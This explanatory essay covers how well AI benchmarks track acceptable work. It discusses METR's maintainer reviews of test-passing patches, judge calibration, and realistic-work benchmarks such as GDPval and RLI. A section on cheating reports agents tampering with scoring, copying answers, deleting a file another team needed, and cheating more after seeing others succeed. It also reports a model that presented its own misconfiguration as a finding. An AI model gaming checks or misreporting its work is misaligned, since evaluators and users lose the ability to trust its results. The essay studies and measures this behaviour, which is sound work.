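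METR made a small comparison of this kind in August 2025. It used 18 issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from two open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. All had been part of METR's trial of developer productivity, and the original programmers had needed 20 minutes to four hours for each, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them through a simple agent program without seeing the tests.

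The model's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% interval of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, each for a different issue, and judged none fit to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. Every submission they reviewed had at least three of the five kinds of fault in this table.

| Fault | Of the 11 that failed the tests | Of the 4 that passed |
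|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four submissions that passed the tests had a fault in its core function, which the tests are supposed to catch. Other kinds of fault were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, but with only four passes, a single submission changes the rate among them by 25 percentage points.

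METR estimated that the average submission needed 42 minutes of repair. Submissions that had passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average and at least 15. The 26-minute average is about a third of the time the original programmers took to write the whole change, so a rejected submission may still save a programmer some work. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each submission with the human version, without consulting the original programmers.

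The finding that none of the passing work was acceptable is based on four submissions. If maintainers accepted 53% of such work, four rejections in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The true acceptance rate for passing work could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 53%. For all 15 submissions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 18%. This is fairly good evidence that a gap existed, but weak evidence of its size.

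METR lists other reasons for caution. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter rules on documentation and testing than most software. METR chose issues that came with many tests, and those issues may be more clearly described than usual. It also spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and a better agent program or a few examples of the project's style might have prevented many of the faults.

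The most common fault among the passing submissions was too few tests, but that finding may also be out of date. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) measures how often tests catch errors deliberately inserted into the code, and reaches the conclusion in its title. But it looked at tests in merged code, so maintainers may already have fixed or rejected weak ones. The researchers also asked the developers of one project how much people had contributed, and got no reply.

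### What maintainers made of SWE-bench solutions

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or code changes, for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches were AI-written, though it concedes they could sometimes have guessed.

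The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. All the human patches pass the benchmark's tests, so human work had a checker gap of 32 points. Much of that gap probably reflects differences of opinion about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% ready.

The average gap for the models was 34.9 points, only slightly more than the human figure, but the models passed the tests less often. METR's averages imply that the models passed on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%. The maintainers would therefore have accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

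METR adjusts for the maintainers' strictness by dividing acceptance rates by 0.68. This raises the models' rate from 23% to about 33% and reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes from this that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad patches that passed, the models' adjusted rate would be about 29% instead of 33%.

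Some of the conditions favoured the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the most common fault among the passing work in 2025, and it removed leftover debugging files. Having only one attempt counted against the models, since human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR says the result does not show a limit on what the models could do with better instructions or feedback.

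Tests that wrongly rejected valid patches seem to have had little effect on METR's results. In its main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. To check this, the maintainers also read 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share with wrongly rejected patches could be as high as 19%, and METR had not picked the tasks at random, but its results barely changed when it allowed for the observed rate. OpenAI found many overly strict tests in its audit, but they came from tasks that a strong model kept failing, where such tests are bound to be concentrated.

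### Whether the gap grew as models improved

A gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers inflates gains only if it widens, so METR compared how fast the two rose. A positive number in the table's last column means test scores rose faster.

| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Growth of the gap, in points a year | Standard error of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment for human patches | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
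| With adjustment | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Adjusted, only models that were the best when released | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| Adjusted, pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Every row shows the gap, but not all of them show it growing. METR calls the evidence for growth weak, and the standard errors leave out the uncertainty from having only five models.

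The gap between the pass rate and the rate of acceptable work should grow somewhat as pass rates rise, even if the checker gets no worse. Suppose reviewers reject 40% of the work that passes, regardless of the model. An old model that passes 30% of tasks produces acceptable work on 18%, and a new one that passes 70% does so on 42%. The gap widens from 12 to 28 points, and a 40-point gain on the benchmark corresponds to a 24-point gain in acceptable work. But both rates grow by the same factor, so the benchmark still measures the proportional improvement correctly. Evaluators should report the share of passing work that reviewers reject for each model as well as the gap, because a rise in that share would mean that passing the check has become weaker evidence of good work.

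The gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers could widen or narrow from one model to the next. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed, but maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. The share of patches that both passed and were accepted hardly changed, so almost none of the benchmark gain came from more mergeable work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which test scores don't measure. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

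METR also converted both scores into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These figures require extrapolation because most SWE-bench tasks take people similar amounts of time. METR draws no conclusion from them about the speed of progress.

The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concludes from METR's merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fitted several lines to the rates, each time leaving out one model and predicting its rate from the rest. A flat line had a smaller average squared error than a rising one, 0.0100 against 0.0129. But with only five points, this method tends to favour the line with the fewest parameters. The flat line also does not capture the large rise that METR observed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude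 3.7 Sonnet. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and stops before Claude Opus 4.5, when many users noticed a jump in quality.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that grades patches by maintainers' standards. Maintainers wrote detailed criteria for its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that must be met before merging. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised edition, version 1.1. The revision prevents an exact comparison, and Cognition sells a coding agent, but the rise strongly suggests that models have improved at more than passing tests.

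Cognition's next version also shows how a ranking can depend on the standard. On version 1.1, six leading models scored within 8 points of one another. Version 2.0 has larger tasks from more projects and stricter criteria, and the same six models' scores span 22 points. SWE-2 ranked third of the six on version 1.1, with 50.0%, and last on version 2.0, with 23.9%. Because Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, these scores don't show which change lowered SWE-2's rank.

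### When a pass comes from cheating

Some work passes because the model avoided doing the task as intended. It may tamper with the scoring, look up the published answer, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared computer system deleted a large file another team was still using.

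Models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate of the 20 models. Small differences between models mean little, since Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a 95% interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

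Cheating at such different rates can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A passes 70% of a benchmark's tasks and cheated on 1% of those passes, while model B passes 75% and cheated on 20%. Without the cheated passes, A's score falls to 69% and B's to 60%. B might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried, so its score without cheating would be between 60% and 75%. The evaluator can narrow that range only by blocking the shortcut and running the tasks again.

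*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found inflation on this scale in an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate. An earlier audit by NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3% of its records from the same benchmark. The amount of cheating found evidently depends on the models, the set-up and how thoroughly the auditor checks.

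For this reason, an evaluator can't subtract Gray Swan's rates from the score on some other benchmark. Instructions alone can change those rates a great deal. In Kouremetis's tests, strict warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more after being told not to. In Vaid (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed.

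A newer model can cheat less than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. If both models had cheated at those rates on a benchmark, and every cheat had earned a pass, the benchmark would have understated the improvement in honest passes by 10 percentage points.

A blind review catches only some cheating. Reviewers will reject code that merely satisfies the tests, but they may well accept a good solution that the model copied from the internet, because the finished work doesn't show that it was copied. The evaluator should therefore also search the log of each run for cheating, but only after the reviewers have given their verdicts, so that the log doesn't reveal the author to them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a model to search its logs and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.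 NIST had people confirm every case it reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover missed cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses them, but this works only for those shortcuts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark scores any run flagged for unfair use of the internet as zero.

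### If an AI will maintain the code

Many of the faults in METR's first study were in documentation, formatting and tests, which exist largely to help the next programmer. METR itself raised the objection in 2025 that these faults may matter less if the next programmer is also an AI. A model writes code faster than a person, can process more of it at once, and costs less per hour, so it might cope with code that a human team would struggle to work on. A reviewer who applies human standards would then be measuring a gap that no longer matters in practice.

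One participant in the LessWrong discussion merges everything an AI writes for his one-person project and fixes problems later, because he works faster that way. He expects a large professional project would reject most of that code. For him, the share of work that passes the tests may be a better guide than the share a scikit-learn maintainer would accept.

The objection can't explain the whole gap, however. METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because they didn't fix the reported problem and others because they broke something else. Both are problems whether a person or an AI maintains the code. METR also thinks it somewhat unlikely that the softer standards will stop mattering, because clear documentation and thorough tests become more useful as a project grows. An AI maintainer would rely on tests to find out that its latest change had broken an earlier one.

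A fault that looks like a matter of style can cause errors later. Lu and colleagues describe a task that required every warning in a program to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. For now, the output on the screen is the same. If someone later changes the function so that warnings go to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. Either a person or a model could make that change, and a model could overlook the remaining lines as easily as a person could.

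An evaluator could measure how much such faults hinder an AI maintainer. She would give a model two versions of the same program, one built from patches that reviewers accepted and one from patches that passed the tests but that reviewers rejected on style alone, and have it make the same series of further changes to both. If it breaks the second version no more often than the first, she can leave style out of the definition of acceptable work for code that only models will touch. Until someone has done this for her kind of software, she can ask reviewers whether each piece of work functions without breaking anything else and, separately, whether they would merge it, then calculate a checker gap for each question.

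## Grading models on realistic work that has no automatic check

Reviewers of AI-written code can compare their verdicts with test results. A letter to an angry customer has no such tests, so an expert's opinion is the only available score. The evaluator has to decide which letters the expert reads, what information the model had when it wrote them, and what question the expert answers about each one.

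### Building the test from real records

Suppose the insurer's claims department wants to know how well a new model writes letters and advises on disputed claims. Its own files are the best source of tasks. The evaluator lists every request for this kind of work from the last quarter and draws 60 at random, because colleagues asked for good examples would probably pick cases that are easy to explain.

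A benchmark built from real projects can still overrepresent some kinds of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider this more realistic than having experts invent tasks. It was also cheap, since the RLI's makers paid freelancers an average of $41 for an old project that had cost the client about $600. But they took only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, so the benchmark has a lot of animation and product design and little ordinary office work.

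The model should get everything the employee had, such as the case file, the earlier correspondence and the company's rules for letters. That includes irrelevant files, because finding the right clause in a crowded folder is part of the job. APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of work in law, consulting and investment banking, deliberately includes files on unrelated companies and projects in a task about one company. RLI and OpenAI's GDPval provide only what the task needs. The evaluator must also remove the employee's own reply, any later message that reveals the outcome, and probably customers' names, although Brand and Burnham warn that cleaning data may make it simpler.

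More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research on the live web, so they can become outdated. Among the public tasks, Brand and Burnham found two that depended on web pages that were no longer accessible, and about 5% that were written as if on a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once the half-year is over. Saving the relevant pages with each task and blocking access to anything published later avoids both problems.

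Conversation is harder to reproduce. All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and grade its response, whereas an employee who received an unclear request would ask about it. The evaluator could have a colleague answer the model's questions during the test, but this would make each run slower and slightly different from the others.

She should set the standard before anyone sees the model's work. A clear standard is whether the head of claims would send the letter unchanged, and that's the one that matters if the department hopes to stop checking every letter. If the department will go on checking, a lower standard may be right, such as whether the draft would save the writer time. As in the blind review of code, she should mix in letters by employees, since some of those will fail too.

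### Rubrics, paired comparisons and model judges

To grade with a rubric, an expert first writes down what a good answer to each task must contain. This is most of the work, because she has to think through every task in advance. Grading is then fairly quick, and two graders will usually agree on a narrow question such as whether a letter gives the right deadline for an appeal. APEX-Agents has a model check answers against rubrics made of self-contained facts, which Brand and Burnham find reasonable for facts of that kind. But a rubric can't list every fault, so a letter that insults the customer could still meet it by stating the right deadline and quoting the right clause.

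In a blind paired comparison, an expert sees two pieces of work without knowing who produced them and chooses the better one. Nobody has to write a rubric, and the expert can respond to anything she notices. But she has to read both pieces in full, and someone has to repeat the comparison for every new model. The original GDPval study used at least two experts per comparison, and the RLI study used three.

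A paired comparison also doesn't measure whether the work is acceptable. A model can win with a letter that nobody should send if the human's letter was poor, or lose with a good letter if the human's was superb. The results also depend on how ties are counted. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro beat the human's work in 60% of comparisons and tied in 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The Pro version was 10 points ahead on wins but only 3 points ahead on wins and ties combined. Brand and Burnham prefer the combined figure because some tasks leave little room to improve on what the human did.

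People tend to favour longer and better-looking work, and little is known about how well GDPval and RLI guard against this. RLI's graders are told to take the view of a reasonable client. Tone can also sway people. Kan and colleagues noticed in November 2026 that users on social media were praising Gemini 4 Neon and complaining about GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra scored 19.3% on their benchmark GDPx and Neon only 10.1%. They think users were reacting to how pleasant the models are to work with, though they have an interest in defending their own benchmark. Pleasantness is worth something to a person who uses a model all day, but the evaluator should ask about it separately so that it doesn't affect the verdict on the work.

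A model judge can apply a rubric or compare two pieces, and it can mark thousands of pieces overnight for a small fraction of an expert's fee. It also brings the familiar biases towards length, position and its own family of models. In Epoch AI's tests of its own work, for example, models preferred their own output to better work by people, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

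The evaluator can test for most of these biases. She can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change. She can pad some letters with repetition, which should never make them win. To test for style bias, she can have an editor polish a few weak letters without changing their content. She can also use a judge from a different developer and see whether its disagreements with the experts still favour one family of models.

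Agreement figures need care, because graders agree quite often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the share of pieces on which two graders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of the work. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90, or 82%, of it. If they actually agree on 90%, they are 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. That is much weaker agreement than the 90% suggests. If experts accept only 3% of the work, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 97% of the time.

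Experts don't fully agree with one another, so their rate of agreement is a sensible standard for an automated grader. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI said the grader was not a full substitute for experts.

### Calibrating a model judge

Before relying on a model judge, the evaluator has experts and the judge grade the same random sample of work. She then calculates two rates. Let h be the share of acceptable work that the judge accepts, and e the share of unacceptable work that it accepts by mistake. If the true acceptance rate in a new batch is u, the judge will accept

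j = h × u + e × (1 − u)

of it. She knows j, so she can solve for u:

u = (j − e) / (h − e)

In an invented example, experts accept 80 of 200 letters. The judge accepts 72 of those 80, so h is 0.90, and 18 of the 120 the experts rejected, so e is 0.15. The judge then marks 1,000 letters by a new model and accepts 54%. The estimated share that experts would accept is (0.54 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 52%. The margin of error is about 7 points either way. Most of it comes from the 200 letters the experts graded, so having the judge mark more letters would reduce it very little.

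The correction works only if h and e are the same for the new model. Suppose the new model's bad letters are more convincing than the old model's, and the judge now accepts 30% of them. The true rate is then 0.24 / 0.60, or 40%, and the evaluator's estimate is 12 points too high.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for RLI. The judge, built from a leading AI agent, opens the model's files and the professional's files and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%, then tested the judge on two other models.

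| Model | Human graders accepted | Model judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

These figures put limits on how often the judge accepted bad work. It accepted about 3% of all the older models' work, so it can't have accepted much more than 3% of their bad work. For GPT-5.5, humans rejected 93.75% of the projects. Even if the judge accepted every good project, it must also have accepted bad projects amounting to 11.65% of the total, or about 12% of the bad ones. For Opus 4.8 the minimum is about 11%. The judge's rate of false acceptance therefore rose to nearly four times its earlier maximum, or higher.

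The checker gap, the difference between the judge's grades and the human grades, was close to zero for the old models but 10 points or more for the new ones, so it inflates the measured gain. Opus 4.8 improved on the older models by nearly 16 points in the judge's grades but by 5 in the human grades.

The calibration method was partly responsible. A threshold that matches overall rates can still be wrong about individual projects. If each of the four older models attempted all 240 projects, the calibration also depended on only about 32 pieces of accepted work. The center's deeper explanation is that judging this work takes the same skill with professional software that the models lack. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge would have to open the 3D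 file and look around to notice.

The judge did rank the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against the human order. That may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better. One who needs the acceptance rate itself can have experts read every piece the judge accepted and a random sample of those it rejected. For GPT-5.5, the judge accepted about 43 of 240 projects, so the experts would still have had much less to read.

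### Epoch AI grades its own work

Epoch AI has built such a test from its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, published in early 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho proposed periodically checking how well AI does tasks that people do regularly. He defended subjective grading by noting that AI safety testers often rate a model's risks by judgement. The agents he tried failed all of his tasks, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

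The Epoch Automation Reports extend the idea to five categories of Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use software tools, as employees do, and Epoch grades the results by hand with a rubric based on what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led six models with an average of 65% each. In November, Hong reported on six models, including Fable 5.2, which averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of these six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data center.

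Benchmark scores would not have predicted a lead of that size, because the two November models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October, according to Jaeho Lee, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index and had set a record of 170 on its mathematics version, but the two models scored the same on Epoch's work.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Hong and colleagues report that when Fable 5.1 was asked to design a graphic and given many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed in so much information that the graph was hard to read. An Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple chart. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

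Another case shows how work can score 65% and still be unusable. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader using a rubric might give it credit for running the experiment, collecting the data and writing a clear report. But that finding was wrong, and a reader who trusted it would have been worse off than with no report.

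The grading items a model meets may be the easy ones. For instance, models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that someone could run. So a score of 65% doesn't mean that the model saves 65% of an employee's time. Someone also has to spend time finding and fixing each mistake.

A model's average rubric score can be much higher than the share of its responses that are acceptable. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items, all essential, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability.

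| Probability of meeting each item | Probability of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true shares of faultless work would be higher than the table shows. Real rubrics also contain items that a manager would forgive. But the table shows how Fable 5.2 could be 17 points ahead of its rival without completing a single task to standard. It also suggests that models may go from almost no acceptable work to mostly acceptable work over the last few points of the scale.

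Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step of its work. If Epoch removes each task that a model learns to do, only tasks that models fail will remain, and the headline result, "none done to standard", will stay true for longer than it should. A fairer account of the October results would count the chart as a success. Evaluators who run similar tests should keep such tasks in the test, or at least publish a running count of the ones they have removed.

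The reports are also limited to one small research organisation, whose staff wrote the standard for their own jobs and may apply it strictly. The 17-point difference at Epoch may not appear elsewhere. On GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. With 206 tasks, a 3-point difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign of a large lead for Fable.

### Why GDPval, RLI and Agents' Last Exam disagree

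Three well-known benchmarks of realistic work have produced very different scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations | An expert prefers the model's work to a human's, or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects | Graders judge the work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
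| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 assignments from professionals in 55 industries | The finished product is complete and correct | 26.2% (July 2026) |

GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, and on average about five people contributed to each task. A professional needs about seven hours to complete one task. In a typical example, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a price list, following World Health Organization standards. The finished work is usually a Word, Excel or similar file. The 74% score belongs to GPT-5.2 Pro, which is several generations old, so today's models would very probably score higher.

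The freelance projects in RLI took people 29 hours on average. One was a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, which the freelancer reported took 60 hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts the total value of the 240 projects at $144,000. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (The Decoder gives 16.1%), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The margin of error on Fable's score is nearly 5 points either way, so its lead over Opus is real, but the order of Opus and GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

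Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote Agents' Last Exam to test predictions that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026). More than 250 professionals supplied tasks that take hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part. A submission fails if it contains an error or is missing a file. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's agent program Codex, had the best result. It scored 8.6% on the hardest group of tasks, where the average for all systems was 2.6%.

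GDPval scores are much higher even though its result is the oldest of the three, so the test date can't explain the difference. The grading method can't explain the gap between GDPval and RLI either, because both compare the model's work with a human's and count a tie as a success. In February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval and about 4% on RLI.

The kind of work is a much better explanation. GDPval mostly needs research and writing, which suit a language model, while RLI needs 3D models, video and sound. The models also had worse tools for RLI. Brand and Burnham point out that popular programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux desktop provided for RLI, so the models had to use less capable substitutes.

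Brand and Burnham also thought it unsurprising that models did badly on projects that take people so long. Later evidence from the Center for AI Safety makes length a less likely cause, because success within RLI doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models fail at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but may finish in minutes digital art or coding that would take a person hours. The center therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon from RLI.

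Strict grading lowers scores considerably on Agents' Last Exam. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* lists two scores for each system on an earlier leaderboard: the share of assignments passed and the mean score, which includes partial credit. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 24.0% but had a mean score of 42.8%. In another agent program, Ale Claw, the same model passed 23.0% with a mean of 45.8%. The choice of grading rule changed the scores by about 20 points and changed which system came first. Even with partial credit, the best system would score far below GDPval's 74%, so the assignments are probably harder too.

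The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on RLI reflects both better models and better test conditions. The first tests gave models an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The models tested in July 2026 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. A buyer can arrange similar conditions, so the higher figure is more useful. But Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the $600 that the average client paid the freelancer. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within the budget, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the roughly one project in six that was good enough.

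None of the three scores therefore measures the share of human work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful as scores on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents rise, but by helping with separate tasks rather than replacing whole jobs. They compare the benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which also covers only a small part of its profession's work. Scores can also rise quickly. APEX-Agents' best overall score in February 2026 was 30%, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% on its corporate law tasks. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers all three professions, but a low score on any of these tests may not be a lasting limit.

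### Realistic work that a program can check

Realistic work can also be easy to check. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built automatically graded tasks from what people had actually done in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands to control a computer. Experts wrote the tasks in existing tests such as Terminal-Bench, and Chu and colleagues argue that experts favor tricky puzzles because they want their tests to be hard.

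The researchers started with 80,870 recordings that programmers had shared on the website asciinema. They used a model to infer each programmer's goal and write an instruction that described the result without the steps. They then used an AI agent to rebuild the computer set-up and write tests. Each set of tests had to pass the original solution, and fail both incomplete versions of it and cases where nothing had been done. The recordings yielded 1,530 finished tasks, and the researchers checked 200 of these by hand for the version they used to compare models.

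Eight models scored between 49.0% and 62.5% on the 200 TerminalWorld tasks. Their published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 57.0% to 82.7%. GPT-5.5 had one of the largest differences, scoring nearly 83% on Terminal-Bench and 53.5% on TerminalWorld. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.20, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Chu and colleagues conclude that success on Terminal-Bench's expert-written puzzles carries over only weakly to real terminal work.

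The correlation of 0.20 is very uncertain because it comes from only eight models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

The models were also close together in ability. Two benchmarks could agree that the models of 2026 are better than those of 2024 and still disagree about the order of eight recent ones, just as height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general but hardly at all among people between 175 and 178 centimetres tall. Chance also has more influence on the order when the models are close. With 200 tasks, each TerminalWorld score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the standard deviation of the eight scores is only 4.3 points. Giving every model the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, but much of the order could still be due to chance.

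Differences in set-up may lower the correlation further. The Terminal-Bench scores are the officially reported ones, while Chu and colleagues ran all eight models in a single agent program. The choice of program affects scores. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 62.5% of the tasks in one program and 45.0% in another, although some of that difference came from technical errors before the agent could start.

The models' failures are better evidence for the claim that Terminal-Bench leaves out a skill that real work needs, because this evidence doesn't depend on how eight models rank. The recordings use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which don't appear in Terminal-Bench. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never used a specialised tool that the original solution had relied on. One agent needed a DjVu document and spent 56 rounds trying to build the file by hand, although two programs for creating one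 were already installed.

TerminalWorld is not a random sample of terminal work either. People mostly share recordings of planned demonstrations, so long, messy searches for a fault are largely missing. The researchers also excluded Windows and programs with a graphical interface, and they favoured longer tasks and specialised tools when they chose the 200 tasks. Making the work checkable also changed it, because every instruction has to state exactly where the result should go and in what format, which a colleague's request seldom does. When three of the researchers compared 150 tasks with the original recordings, they judged 90.7% faithful to what the person had been trying to do.

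The tests accept any route to the right result, and agents typically shared only about a fifth of their commands with the human solution. But Chu and colleagues checked the tests against correct, empty and incomplete solutions, which doesn't measure how often the tests would pass work that is complete but careless. An evaluator can also use automatic tests for part of her own sample. In the claims department, a program could check the spreadsheet formulas and the dates and amounts in the letters, so that the experts could spend their time on the advice.

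## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that need judgement

If a program checks the dates and formulas, the insurer's experts only have to grade the advice, though that takes the longest. The department may have to decide about a new model before the experts have graded any of its advice, when the only evidence is a large gain in mathematics or programming. That gain is evidence of better advice only to the extent that progress in those subjects carries over to giving advice.

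### The case for transfer and the case against it

To finish a long programming task, a model has to break the job into parts, remember what it has tried, notice when a result looks wrong, and go back. RLVR makes these habits more common because attempts that show them pass the checker more often. Writing a legal memo also requires planning and noticing mistakes, such as one page contradicting another. If training strengthens planning and error correction in general, memos should improve even though no memos were checked during training. This kind of transfer has surprised specialists before, when training to predict the next word of ordinary web text produced models that beat systems built for particular language tasks.

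Some parts of a memo have no counterpart in programming. People who expect progress to carry over to those parts point to rubrics and model judges, which let a developer reward a model within seconds for work that no ordinary program could grade.

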